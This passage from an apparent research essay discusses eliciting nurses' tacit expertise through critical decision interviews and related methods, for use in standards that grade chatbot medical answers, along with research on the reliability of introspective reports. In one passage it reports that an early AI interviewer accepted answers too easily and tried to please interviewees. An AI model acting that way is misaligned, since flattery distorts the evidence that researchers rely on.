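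An interviewer doesn't need to ask every question at every decision point. Klein and MacGregor ran the interview differently in each field, and they advise leaving out questions about conscious deliberation unless the purpose is basic research. Someone collecting standards for chatbot answers could also leave out the questions about stress and time pressure, and spend the time on cues, hypotheticals and novice errors.

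### The nurse's interview

In an invented example, a nurse at a walk-in clinic chooses the case of a nine-week-old boy seen the previous month. The mother had measured his temperature at 38.2 °C at home and given him paracetamol. By the time they reached the clinic it was down to 37.4 °C and he was asleep. A junior colleague was about to send them home, but the nurse sent the baby to hospital, where tests found a bacterial infection in his blood.

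The nurse's first account takes four minutes and gives hardly any reasons. The nurse looked in, thought the baby "wasn't right" and rang the hospital. The interviewer places the decision on the timeline about two minutes after the nurse entered the room, and the test result on the next morning.

The interviewer asks what the nurse saw in those two minutes, and the nurse says the baby was asleep. When the interviewer asks what was odd about that, the nurse has to think. "I undressed him and he stayed asleep. At nine weeks they shout at you when the vest comes off." The mother had also said he had been very good all day. "She meant it as good news," says the nurse, "but he'd had a temperature that morning, so it worried me."

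The interviewer asks the nurse what someone newly qualified would have made of the baby. The nurse answers at once, "What my colleague made of him. The temperature's down, he's settled, the medicine's worked."

The interviewer then changes one detail at a time and asks what the nurse would have done. If the baby had screamed when undressed, the nurse would have been less alarmed but would still have sent him to hospital, because a fever at home is enough at that age. Asked what would change if he had been two years old with the same temperature, the nurse says, "Then the temperature wouldn't decide it. I'd offer him a drink and a toy and see what he did." If he had been nine weeks old and just as quiet but had never had a fever, the nurse would have examined him and asked about feeding before deciding, since some babies are just quiet.

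The cue was a combination of the boy's age, his fever and his quietness. At his age the fever alone required urgent assessment, and his quietness was a further warning, although the mother and the junior colleague both found it reassuring. In a two-year-old, the same temperature alone would not settle whether urgent assessment was needed. Besides the age limit, the interviewer has learnt that a normal reading after medicine does not cancel the earlier fever, that the meaning of quietness depends on the rest of the case, and that it is worth noticing whether a baby wakes when undressed.

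The transcript still doesn't capture all of the nurse's skill. The nurse has not said how drowsy is too drowsy, and perhaps cannot, just as the fire commander could not describe the feel of a dangerous roof. The answers about the two-year-old and the screaming baby are only predictions, and experts can be wrong about what they would do as well as about why they did something.

### Thinking aloud

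An interviewer can avoid relying on the expert's memory by asking the expert to think aloud while working on a case. The nurse would read a chatbot's answer and say whatever came to mind, and an analyst would later sort the recorded remarks into types, such as noticing a cue, forming a hypothesis or looking for more information. Hoffman recommends difficult cases for this, because experts show little of their reasoning on routine ones. In one of Hoffman's studies, two experts in reading aerial photographs came across a hard radar image, and the recording contains much of their slow "detective work".

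Thinking aloud suits questions about the order in which someone reads and reasons, such as whether the nurse checks the baby's age before reading the advice or goes back to it afterwards. It is a poor way to collect everything an expert knows. Hoffman and another group each compared it with methods such as interviews and sorting tasks, and both found that it took a lot of effort and yielded less information about the concepts of the field. A nurse who recognises a bad answer in three seconds may also say nothing until "no, that's wrong", but an interviewer can come back to that moment with a hypothetical question.

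### Applied cognitive task analysis

A full critical decision interview needs a skilled interviewer, and many organisations do not have one. Militello, Hutton and colleagues developed a lighter set of methods in *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology* (1997) for training designers, first in the US Navy and then in private companies. These designers had little time and little guidance on how to interview experts about their thinking.

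The first method is the task diagram, in which the expert divides a job into three to six steps and says which need the most thought. The nurse might list taking the history, examining the baby, deciding how urgent the case is and explaining the plan to the parent, then pick out the examination and the decision about urgency. The diagram is deliberately shallow, so that the interviewer doesn't spend an hour on a step that anyone could learn from a manual.

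In the second method, the knowledge audit, the interviewer goes through a list of things that experts generally do better than beginners and asks for a real example of each. The list includes noticing cues that others miss, seeing the whole situation, spotting anomalies, improvising, and knowing when equipment is misleading. For each example, the interviewer asks what cues and strategies the expert used and why a beginner would find it hard. One fire commander explained that crews searching for victims in a dark building stop, hold their breath and listen, because beginners mistake the sound of their own breathing for a victim's. Militello and colleagues found that explaining each category before asking about it produced more concrete answers.

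The question about equipment is easy to adapt to AI. Militello and colleagues observe that novices usually believe whatever the equipment shows, so an interviewer could ask the nurse about a time when a computer's advice looked right but was wrong.

The audit covers more ground than a critical decision interview, but Militello and colleagues acknowledge that its examples have less detail and give less sense of how events developed. It therefore fits best near the start of a project, when nobody yet knows which judgments are difficult. The longer interview is worth the extra time once the team knows which judgment it wants to understand, such as how nurses judge a baby's drowsiness. The evidence that the lighter tools are better than ordinary questioning is weak, because students who used them produced mostly similar results to students who made up their own questions.

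Leahy and Siu (2024), in *Tell Me What You Want (What You Really, Really Want)*, consider using these methods to design robots. They suggest that designers may also have to shadow the expert at work, since interviews tend to miss what experts do automatically. An observer at the clinic might have seen the nurse undress every feverish baby before speaking to the parent, a habit the nurse might never have thought to mention.

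### Probing on AI outputs

The simulation interview, the third method in Militello and colleagues' set, comes closest to what an AI developer might want. The expert reads or watches a challenging scenario and lists its main events and decisions. For each one, the interviewer asks what the expert thinks is going on, what they would do, what information led to that view, whether another interpretation is reasonable, and what mistakes a novice would make. The scenario can be a written exercise with a map or diagram, and the researchers were surprised to find that realism mattered little as long as the situation was hard.

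A chatbot's answer could serve as the scenario, though Militello and colleagues did not try this. The nurse might first read only the parent's message and say what a good answer must do. The nurse would then read the answer and stop wherever their opinion of it changed. If the nurse stopped at the advice to watch the baby for a day, the interviewer could ask which words in the parent's message made that advice dangerous, whether the same advice would be acceptable for a two-year-old, and why a parent might miss the problem.

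Nurses don't have to recall the case in this kind of interview, because all of it is on the page. Several nurses can look at the same answer, which makes it easier to see where they disagree. The interviewer can also change one detail, such as the baby's age, and show the nurse the new version, so the nurse actually judges it instead of predicting how they would. The interview also uses exactly the material the developers want judged.

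On the other hand, reading a chatbot's answer carries no stakes comparable to the nurse's decision at the clinic about whether to overrule a colleague. As with ratings, the nurse reviewing these answers also never learns the outcome, and could confidently explain a mistaken objection. Someone paid to comment on answers may also look harder for faults than they would in ordinary work.

A text also limits which cues come up. The nurse would probably never mention undressing the baby while reading a chat transcript, because the baby is not there. But that memory suggests a question for the chatbot to ask, such as whether the baby wakes normally for feeds, provided that asking does not delay urgent advice. A project could therefore start with remembered incidents to discover the cues, then use AI answers to find out which of them an expert can judge from text. I expect this order to work better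 than the reverse, because a cue missing from the answers will not come up in an interview based on them.

### Time and effort

Klein and MacGregor allowed about two hours for each interview, and Cibulski and colleagues give the same figure. Cibulski and colleagues also report that the method's developers recommend recording the session and using two interviewers, so that one can keep the conversation going while the other takes notes and builds the timeline.

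Most of the work comes after the interviews. Hoffman estimates that an experienced typist needs seven to ten hours to transcribe one hour of an expert thinking aloud, and that sorting the remarks into categories takes considerable further time. If interviews take as long to transcribe, two-hour interviews with ten nurses would take two interviewers a combined 40 hours to conduct, and the 20 hours of recordings would take 140 to 200 hours to type. Speech recognition now removes most of the typing, but someone still has to correct the drug names and decide what a nurse meant by "not right".

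Analysts can save time by accepting a less complete analysis. In one of Hoffman's shortcuts, a second researcher takes notes during the interview, and the team then marks only the statements relevant to its purpose. The students in Militello and colleagues' study had six hours of training in the lighter methods and a three-hour slot for each interview. Each student then had four hours to turn the notes from two interviews into a table of difficult judgments, at least ten learning objectives and revisions to a training manual.

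Ratings are much quicker to collect than interviews. At three minutes per answer, the ten nurses could rate 400 answers in the 20 hours their interviews would take, and nobody would have to analyse a transcript. The interviews are a better use of the nurses' time only if the cues they produce apply to many answers. A story about one unusual patient might not apply to any, but a finding about how to interpret quietness in a feverish baby could apply to every similar conversation a chatbot has.

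Experts seem to like the interviews. When Klein and MacGregor entered a new field, people were often suspicious at first but became curious and then proud, and some who had not been on the interview list came forward because they wanted a record of their expertise. That goodwill could help a project that needs busy nurses to come back and check its results.

### AI interviewers

Using a language model to conduct the interviews would save the interviewers' time, though not the nurses'. The evidence that models can do this well comes mostly from other kinds of interview. *Capturing Inner Experience At Scale* (Carmon, Bersch and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Geiecke and Jaravel in which an AI interviewer asked people about subjects such as their decisions and political views, and received quality ratings comparable to those of an average human expert. Because the study covered general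 topics, it does not establish that a model would notice when a nurse's "he was asleep" needed a follow-up question.

Carmon and colleagues built an AI interviewer for a more demanding method, in which a beeper goes off at random moments and an interviewer later helps the person describe exactly what they were experiencing. They first told a model to read the published transcripts and interview in the style of Russell Hurlburt, who invented the method. The model strayed from the moment of the beep, missed unclear descriptions, accepted answers too easily and tried to please people.

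The team, which included Hurlburt, then wrote down the judgments an interviewer has to make before speaking. The model now scores each description on eleven qualities, such as whether it concerns the right moment and whether the person has explained a vague word like "thinking". It keeps a list of what the interview has established, what remains uncertain and what it has ruled out, and treats new information as uncertain by default. It then chooses a weak point and asks one non-leading question about it. Its instructions state that a fluent answer may still be empty, and forbid praising people or confirming their interpretations.

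Carmon and colleagues have assessed this version only qualitatively and have not yet formally compared it with expert interviewers. Their design could still be adapted to critical decision interviews. A model could keep separate lists of what the nurse noticed at the time, what the nurse learnt later and what is still unclear, and ask another question whenever the nurse gave a conclusion without saying what cue led to it. It would also need something like their rule for pausing when a person becomes distressed, since some nurses will choose to talk about a baby who died.

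Claims about AI interviewers need checking against the studies they cite. *Cognitive Task Analysis in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Johnson, 2025) cites *Investigating Knowledge Elicitation Automation with Large Language Models* (van den Bent, Pernisch and Schlobach, 2025) as evidence that AI interviewers are faster than human ones but learn less. In that study, however, ChatGPT took the place of the expert, not the interviewer. The comparison involved only two human experts, and the journal rejected the paper. A model answering in place of a nurse can supply what is in its training data, but the interview is meant to find out what the nurse knows that is not in that data.

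None of the AI interviewers described here was built for critical decision interviews. Researchers could test one designed for that purpose by randomly assigning nurses to a human or an AI interviewer and having each nurse discuss a difficult case. Other experts would then judge the cues from each interview without knowing which interviewer had obtained them. The researchers could also check whether those cues helped people or automated judges spot dangerous answers they would otherwise have approved.

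## How reliable and complete the interviews are

The nurse at the walk-in clinic gave a convincing account of why a nine-week-old boy with a normal temperature needed to go to hospital. Before developers turn such an account into a standard for chatbot answers, they need to know whether the nurse would give the same account next month and whether another analyst would draw the same cues from the transcript. They also need to know whether a cheaper method would have found as much, and whether the cues distinguish sick babies from healthy ones. Good results on some of these points don't guarantee good results on the others.

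### Repeating the interview

One way to check an interview's reliability is to repeat it. Plant and Stanton (2016), in *The development of the Schema World Action Research Method (SWARM)*, did this with an incident interview they had developed for aviation. Its prompts cover what the person already knew or expected, what the surroundings showed, and what the person did. Reliability was high when they used the method on two separate occasions. This is encouraging for incident interviews in general, but the case study covered one aviation incident, and the prompts differ from those of the critical decision method (CDM).

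A repeated story may be consistent partly because the teller has practiced it. After telling colleagues about the baby three or four times, the clinic nurse may partly be remembering those conversations, and could give the same account twice even if it was wrong.

Knowing the outcome can also shape both versions. Plant (2015), in *Investigations into Aeronautical Decision Making using the Perceptual Cycle Model*, observes that hindsight makes bad decisions easy to see, and instead tries to establish why pilots' actions made sense to them at the time. The clinic nurse knew about the blood infection before the first interview and would still know at the second. A note the nurse wrote that night, before the test result came back, would be a better check than another interview a month later.

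A second interview can add to the first or contradict it. If the nurse mentions only in the second interview that the baby's hands were cold, the first was incomplete. If the nurse now says that the baby woke when undressed but didn't cry, one of the accounts is wrong, and the cue may have to be dropped. A single reliability figure can hide which kind of difference occurred.

Repeat interviews can also give a rough estimate of how many cues are still missing. If the nurse mentions eight cues in each of two interviews, and six are the same, the second interview recovered 75 per cent of the cues from the first. If the eight cues in the second interview are also 75 per cent of all the nurse's cues, there are about 11 in total (8 ÷ 0.75), and the two interviews together found ten of them. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how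 many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The method assumes that every cue is equally likely to come up in each interview, which is unrealistic here. A cue that the nurse cannot put into words will be missing from both interviews, so the true number is probably higher than 11.

### Coding the same transcript

An analyst has to decide what the expert's words mean. The analyst could record "I undressed him and he stayed asleep" as "drowsy" or as "does not respond to handling". "Drowsy" would fit every sleeping baby, so an automated judge that used that label would raise many false alarms.

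*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) measured how well two people agreed on this kind of coding. The study used CDM to find out how nurses in neonatal intensive care recognise necrotising enterocolitis, a disease in which part of a newborn's bowel becomes infected and dies. It mostly affects babies with a low birth weight and kills 20 to 40 per cent of those who get it. Early detection is critical, but the first signs are easy to mistake for those of an immature digestive system.

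The researchers interviewed 19 nurses from three hospitals for one and a half to two hours each. Fourteen were highly experienced nurses whose managers had nominated them as experts in assessing patients, and they averaged ten years in neonatal intensive care. The other five averaged two years. Each nurse described a case in which they had suspected the disease and been right. The interviewer then asked for a case in which they had suspected it and been wrong, and one in which they had missed it.

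The researchers divided the stories at every point where the nurse's view of the baby changed. This produced 117 passages, an average of 3.8 per incident, which works out at about 31 incidents. Two people independently coded a random sample of 24 passages, and one of them then coded the rest. Militello reports their agreement as kappa, which removes the matches that two people would reach by chance:

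kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The coders' agreement, measured by kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.808 on which cues were present, 0.815 on how concerned the nurse was, 0.739 on whether the nurse suspected the disease, and 0.495 on what the nurse did. If chance alone would have produced agreement on half the passages, a kappa of 0.808 would mean that the coders agreed on about 22 of the 24 passages, and a kappa of 0.495 would mean that they agreed on about 18.

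The good result for cues matters most to a project that wants to collect them. The weak result for actions is more surprising, since what a nurse did would seem easier to determine than how worried the nurse was. It is also a problem for AI developers, because a scoring standard has to specify what a good answer should tell the parent to do. But 24 passages are too few for a precise estimate. On the same assumption about chance, the figure for actions has a margin of error of about ±0.35.

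The coders also worked on passages that somebody had already marked off using the timeline from the interview, so their agreement doesn't show whether two analysts would divide a story in the same places. Dividing a story takes a lot of judgment. Klein and MacGregor describe their analysis of decision points as "largely inferential", although they followed a set coding scheme. Wong (2003), in *Critical Decision Method data analysis*, criticises the two main publications on CDM for not explaining the analysis well, and proposes a more systematic way to collate and organise the interviews. Good agreement within one team is therefore only weak evidence that a different team would get the same results from the same recordings.

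A checklist can make coding more consistent. The one that Klein and MacGregor used for city fires has nine headings, including the building, the weather and the risk to life, with specific cues, such as the colour of the smoke, listed under them. They based the headings on cues that fire officers had already mentioned. If they had written the list before the interviews, coders might have agreed just as well but had nowhere to record a cue that nobody had anticipated. A sensible compromise for the fever project would be for two analysts to read the first few transcripts without a checklist, then agree on one and keep a heading for anything that doesn't fit.

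### What the neonatal nurses added to the textbooks

The nursing textbooks of the time already listed the common signs of necrotising enterocolitis. Militello found that the textbooks often mixed early and late signs in a single list and concentrated on the abdomen. The nurses' accounts added the order in which the signs appear and a way to interpret them in combination.

The researchers sorted the signs into three groups. Early bowel signs include a swelling abdomen, milk left in the stomach after feeds, and traces of blood in the stool that only a test can detect. Signs of infection include a change in colour or activity, more frequent pauses in breathing, an unstable temperature, and the "look of the baby". Late bowel signs include a hard or discoloured abdomen and visible blood in the stool.

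An experienced nurse who sees one or two early bowel signs becomes suspicious and looks for others. If two or more occur together with signs of infection, the nurse will usually tell a doctor or the nurse in charge, so that the baby's feeds can stop while a doctor investigates. Any late sign means the baby needs immediate attention. The nurses also interpreted each sign in light of the particular baby, and searched the chart for a harmless explanation before deciding it mattered.

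The nurses' framework is much more useful than a flat list, and close to what a scoring standard needs, because it connects combinations of signs to actions. A grader using a textbook's list could check whether an answer mentioned a swollen abdomen, and one using the nurses' framework could also check whether the answer treated the swelling as more serious when the baby had changed colour. But "look of the baby" is as vague as the clinic nurse's "wasn't right". The interviews established that nurses use this sign but didn't describe it well enough for another person to recognise it.

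Other nursing studies support the emphasis on combinations of cues. In *The Critical Decision Method in Uncovering the Cognitive Work of Nursing*, Gazarian (2012) reviewed 11 articles from eight studies. Five of the studies looked at the cues behind clinical judgments, on subjects including critical illness in newborns, aggression in patients with brain injuries and the warning signs of cardiac arrest. Nurses watched for patterns of subtle and ambiguous signs over time rather than relying on single cues, and constantly compared the patient's present state with the earlier one.

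The interview method may account for some of this finding, because an interviewer who builds a timeline and asks what changed will hear a lot about change. The finding still helps explain the parent's message to the chatbot. "Unusually quiet" compares the baby's behavior now with what the parent has seen as normal over ten weeks. The chatbot has no earlier observations, so it has to take the parent's comparison seriously, or ask for one if the parent hasn't given one.

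### Whether other methods would find as much

A comparison with textbooks shows that the nurses knew something the books left out, but not that a two-hour interview about a past case was needed to find it. Militello did not ask a similar group of nurses directly which signs come early, which come late and which are worrying when they occur together. Such a group might have produced much the same framework. This possibility is worth taking seriously because ordinary questioning did about as well as the lighter interview tools in the student trial.

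A fair comparison would give each method the same amount of the experts' time. It would also count only useful cues, since an interviewer can lengthen any list by asking "anything else?" until the nurse names signs that never affect a decision. Klein and MacGregor argue that CDM has an advantage over more controlled think-aloud methods because it deals with real incidents in context. This is a plausible reason to expect better results, but it is not a measurement of what the method finds.

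The neonatal study also compared experts with less experienced nurses and, to the researchers' surprise, found few differences in how the two groups assessed the disease. Militello suggests that the less experienced group still had too much experience, since all five had been nurses for at least two years. With only five nurses in that group, the study could also have missed real differences. Klein and MacGregor describe an earlier CDM study that compared student tank platoon leaders with their instructors and found that the instructors were noticeably more sensitive to the details of the situation.

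Another possible explanation is that the two groups of nurses differed in skills that the interviews did not capture. A nurse with two years' experience may know that a change in colour is a warning sign, while a nurse with ten years' experience notices a fainter change, or notices it an hour earlier. Both would describe the same cue, and the analysts would code their accounts alike. If so, a standard based on these interviews would include what competent nurses know but omit some of what makes the best nurses better. It could still help improve a chatbot whose answers are worse than a competent nurse's, but a developer should not claim that it captures all of an expert's judgment.

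### How many interviews are enough

The number of interviews limits what a project can find. If a cue comes up in a proportion *p* of interviews, the chance that *n* interviews all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Ten interviews have an 11 per cent chance of missing a cue that comes up in one interview in five, and 19 interviews have a chance of just over 1 per cent. For a cue that comes up in one interview in 20, the chances are 60 and 38 per cent. A study of 19 nurses should therefore find most common cues but could easily miss a rare one.

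The calculation assumes that the interviews are independent. Nurses who trained together or work on the same ward share habits and stories, so ten of them may contribute little more than five nurses from different places. The neonatal study used three hospitals, which helps reduce this overlap. The choice of incident also matters, because asking about a missed case could reveal a sign that nurses tend to overlook, which might never come up if everyone described a success.

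Stopping when new interviews no longer produce new cues is a reasonable rule for capturing what nurses can readily say, but it can't detect what none of them can say. If all the nurses share a habit that none of them thinks to mention, the interviews will stop producing new cues while that habit is still missing from the transcripts.

The same problem affects any estimate of how much an expert leaves out. Such an estimate requires a complete list of the relevant cues, but in practice someone has to assemble the list, often by pooling what several experts said. A nurse who mentions 12 of the 20 cues on a pooled list is counted as omitting 40 per cent. The true omission rate is higher if the list lacks cues that everybody missed. The list may also include unhelpful cues that only one nurse uses, and leaving those out is no loss.

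### Whether the cues are right

Klein and MacGregor say that virtually every time they showed a finished report to the experts they had interviewed, the experts were pleased with its accuracy. Some passed it on to colleagues, hoping to be better understood. This is good evidence that the reports described the experts' thinking as the experts saw it. Their approval can't show that a cue predicts illness, or even that the expert used it, because experts can be wrong about their own reasons.

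The neonatal study did not test the signs against outcomes either. It counted how often nurses mentioned each sign at each of four levels of concern, from slight suspicion to the greatest worry. The table gives the percentage of passages in which nurses mentioned each of three early signs.

| Sign | Level 1 (28 passages) | Level 2 (20) | Level 3 (43) | Level 4 (26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swelling abdomen | 29% | 45% | 44% | 19% |
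| Milk left in the stomach | 25% | 50% | 28% | 23% |
| Hidden blood in the stool | 11% | 40% | 19% | 12% |

All three signs came up less often at the highest level of concern than at the second. A swollen abdomen is still worrying in a very sick baby, so the nurses probably mentioned these signs less because by then they had more dramatic ones to talk about. The percentages show how often nurses mentioned each sign as their concern grew. A developer who used them as weights in a rubric would be mistaking how often a sign was mentioned for how much it matters.

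A sign is less useful the more often it appears in babies who don't have the disease. Militello notes that all of the early signs are likely to appear at some point during a baby's stay in intensive care, whether or not the baby is developing the disease. As an invented example, suppose that 50 of 1,000 babies in intensive care develop the disease, which is within Militello's range of 1 to 7.7 per cent, and that a swelling abdomen appears in 80 per cent of them and 30 per cent of the others. The sign would then appear in 40 babies with the disease and 285 without it, so only about one in eight of the babies with the sign would have the disease.

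A sign of infection might also appear in 70 per cent of the babies with the disease and 10 per cent of the others, regardless of whether the abdomen is swollen. Both signs would then appear in 28 babies with the disease and about 28 without it, so a baby with both would have about a one in two chance of having the disease. Two weak signs can therefore justify calling a doctor when neither would alone. The example makes the nurses' strategy believable, but its result depends entirely on invented percentages, and interviews about memorable cases cannot supply the real ones. To find those, somebody would have to record the signs in every baby on the ward before the diagnosis was known, including the many babies who turned out to be fine.

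The incidents in which nurses had been wrong can keep a developer from overstating how reliable the cues are when writing a rule. A false alarm shows that a cue, or a combination of cues, can mislead, and a missed case shows that the disease can develop without the signs the nurse was looking for. These incidents can't be used to estimate error rates, though, because nurses chose which mistakes to describe and had probably forgotten most of the ordinary false alarms.

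### What training studies can show

The strongest quantitative evidence for CTA comes from training. A meta-analysis found that instruction based on CTA had a large overall advantage over instruction based on other ways of identifying what to teach. The difference was 0.871 standard deviations (Hedges's *g*). If scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, the average trainee taught with CTA-based material would do better than about 81 per cent of the other trainees.

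The size of the advantage varied substantially by CTA method and training context, and the number of studies was relatively small. The average of 0.871 is therefore not a reliable estimate of the benefit of a critical decision interview, and even less so for one conducted with nurses about chatbot answers.

Better training results are also indirect evidence that the content is right, but its strength depends on the test. If trainees taught with the nurses' framework detected more real cases of bowel disease without raising more false alarms, the framework would have to be at least roughly correct. Higher scores on a written exam based on the same interviews would show only that the trainees had learnt what the experts said. Part of the advantage could also come from clearer or more detailed instruction.

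Interviews can be useful even if they don't produce a set of correct rules. Klein and MacGregor gave short case studies of how data analysts worked to a sponsor who was considering an expert system to do the job. After reading them, the sponsor understood the analysts' expertise better and abandoned the project. For the bowel disease, Militello proposed teaching the framework to new nurses and designing electronic charts that make changes over time obvious. In both uses, a nurse at the bedside can add what the framework leaves out.

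A new nurse who learns that "look of the baby" matters will see hundreds of babies, sometimes with a colleague pointing out what is wrong, and will gradually learn which visible signs the phrase refers to. An automated judge given the same phrase as a scoring criterion has only the words. Material that is good enough to start a person learning may therefore be too incomplete to use as a scoring standard, and a large benefit in training people is weak evidence that training a model would help as much.

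## How experts' explanations go wrong and how to check them

The clinic nurse said the nine-week-old was worrying because he stayed asleep while being undressed. That may be the real reason, or the nurse may have reacted to the baby's colour and settled on the undressing later because it made sense of the decision. The explanation would sound equally sincere on the recording either way. If it was wrong, a developer who built a scoring standard on it would be using a cue that had nothing to do with the nurse's skill.

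### Invented reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) is the classic case against trusting people's explanations of their own judgments. In one experiment, 52 shoppers looked at four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. None gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested that it could have mattered, virtually all denied it.

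People also say they were influenced by things that had no effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read it without a passage about the baby's messy crib, some without a description of the baby, and some without either. The cuts did not detectably change how moving the students found the scene. Yet 86 per cent of those who had read the crib passage said it had increased the impact. Students whose version left out the passage were shown it afterwards and predicted that it would have had much the same effect.

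Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain a judgment often don't consult any memory of making it. They work out what would plausibly have caused it, as an onlooker would, and are right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. An expert's invented reasons could be especially hard to detect. A nurse's ideas about what should matter in a feverish baby come from textbooks and colleagues, so even a false explanation of how the nurse reached a judgment would probably be medically sound.

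The experiments have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. They deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than their subjects' reports. A factor can change a choice without being its main cause, so people may have been right that something else mattered more. None of the subjects was an expert making a practised judgment.

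Those experiments compared groups, so they could seldom show that a particular person's explanation was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) did so in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face and asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed only 13 per cent of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26 per cent even counting later suspicions. They explained the swapped choices as confidently and in as much detail as their real ones, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness.

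Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick on people rating AI answers. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers, and for four of the pairs the next page presented the rejected answer as the worker's choice. The workers reported only 9 per cent of these swaps. One worker chose an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. When the next page showed the other answer, which says that Lucifer is a planet, the worker praised it as "specific and accurate".

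Some of Wu's workers may have noticed a swap and said nothing, and some wrote justifications that still described the answer they had originally picked. They were also lay people reading unfamiliar text. A nurse would probably notice if advice to wait replaced advice to seek urgent care, but might miss a swap between two acceptable answers about fluids. So adding a comment box to a rating form doesn't guarantee that developers will learn the reason for the rating. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many ratings are themselves made up on the spot.

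To check for invented reasons, an interviewer can give another nurse the bare facts of the case and ask what the first nurse's reasons probably were. If the guesses match the reasons given in the interview, those reasons may still be true, but the first nurse could have produced them without remembering anything. Few people would guess that the baby stayed asleep while the first nurse undressed him, so this detail is better evidence of a real memory.

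### Memories and inferences

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the accuracy of a report depends on what the interviewer asks and when. People can say what they are attending to while they work, and can often recall it immediately afterwards. If the interviewer waits too long, or asks about something they never attended to, they have to infer an answer. In one card-sorting experiment Ericsson and Simon discuss, people stated their rule as they went along and put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

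Sorting cards by a rule is much simpler than assessing a baby, and Ericsson and Simon accept that people report less of a process once it has become automatic. They quote an earlier psychologist as saying that a record of someone's thoughts is reliable "only for what it positively contains". The nurse may have used the baby's colour in the assessment without mentioning it.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are paying attention to and what they are feeling, and can often describe the intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon accept that people may not know why they did something. An interviewer can therefore trust an answer to "What did you notice?" more than an answer to "Why did you decide that?"

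Ericsson and Simon think general questions such as "How do you do this?" invite people to fill gaps in their memory. The critical decision interview reduces this risk by asking about one particular incident, but it usually takes place weeks afterwards and includes hypothetical questions. Ericsson and Simon point out that people can't answer these from memory, since the imagined event never happened. Analysts should label the nurse's answer about the screaming baby as a prediction in the transcript, so that nobody mistakes it for an observation.

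Careful interviewing may help people recover what they experienced. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the experiment with the faces but added a guided interview for one of the three swapped choices. The interviewer returned the photograph face down and helped the person recall the moment of choosing, asking for instance what they had seen and felt. People detected 80 per cent of the swaps after this interview, but without it they did about as badly as people in the original experiment.

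This result is encouraging for the critical decision interview, which also takes people back to a specific moment. But people who noticed the swap showed only that they remembered which face they had chosen, and they could still have been wrong about why. Petitmengin and colleagues also describe signs that someone is recalling an experience rather than theorising about it. The person slows down, looks away from the interviewer, and gives concrete details of time and place. Words like "usually" often mean that the person has started generalising. "I undressed him and he stayed asleep" sounds like a memory, whereas "you always check how a baby responds" could come from a lecture. A vivid memory can still be wrong, so these signs are useful mainly for deciding when to ask another question.

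More recent evidence suggests that people know their own reasons better than earlier studies implied. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes or films that differed on nine features, and then say how much each feature had mattered. On average, their answers correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 with the weights implied by their choices in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 in a study of films. Observers who had seen all the choices were less accurate, which suggests that people were not simply inferring their reasons from their own behaviour. However, the researchers had given everyone a list of the features, whereas the nurse's interviewer is trying to find out what should be on the list.

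### When explaining changes the judgment

Explaining a judgment can also change it. In *Thinking Too Much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), students tasted five strawberry jams that trained tasters for Consumer Reports had ranked between 1st and 44th out of 45. The ratings of students who simply tasted the jams had an average correlation of 0.55 with the trained tasters' ranking, compared with 0.11 for students who wrote down their reasons for liking or disliking the jams before rating them. Wilson and Schooler argue that people think of reasons that are easy to put into words and then adjust their opinion to fit.

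The students were not experts, and it is not a mistake to like a jam that professional tasters dislike. Halberstadt and Levine (1999) found a similar effect on a task with right answers. Self-described basketball experts who analysed their reasons before predicting the results of tournament games picked fewer winners than those who did not.

Describing a face can also make it harder to recognise, which is a worry for anyone asking a nurse to describe the "look of the baby". Alogna and colleagues (2014) replicated this effect in more than 20 laboratories. People who watched a video of a robbery and then described the robber were less likely to pick him out of a line-up than people who did an unrelated task instead. The drop was about 16 percentage points when they described him shortly before the line-up, but only about four when they did so straight after the video.

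Explaining does not generally make people perform worse, though. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) pooled 94 studies, with almost 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke while doing a task with people who did it silently. On average, simply thinking aloud had an effect on performance indistinguishable from zero (a correlation of −0.03), and people told to describe or explain their thoughts did better than the silent group. Despite that average, thinking aloud has changed people's accuracy at simple addition and at choosing between gambles. But explanation seems to help with many problems that people can reason through, and the harm appears mostly in judgments about things that are hard to put into words, such as tastes and faces.

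An interviewer can check for this by asking the nurse to rate the chatbot's answer before and after discussing it. If the score rises from two out of ten to five, the explanation may fit the second rating but cannot fully account for the first. The nurse may have noticed something useful while talking, or may have talked themselves out of a sound judgment. Both scores are worth keeping until there is other evidence, such as what happened to the baby or how other nurses rated the answer.

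Wu suggests the opposite order, with raters stating their criteria before choosing. This would probably make ratings more consistent and easier to audit. But it is a poor fit for a project on tacit knowledge, because a nurse who has just written three criteria may judge the answer by those criteria and ignore a feeling that something else is wrong.

### Hindsight

Once people know how a case ended, they remember its earlier stages differently. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) gave people accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how the event had turned out. People who were told an outcome thought it had been more likely all along than people who weren't. They were largely unaware that this had influenced them, and they couldn't ignore the outcome even when asked to answer as if they didn't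 know it.

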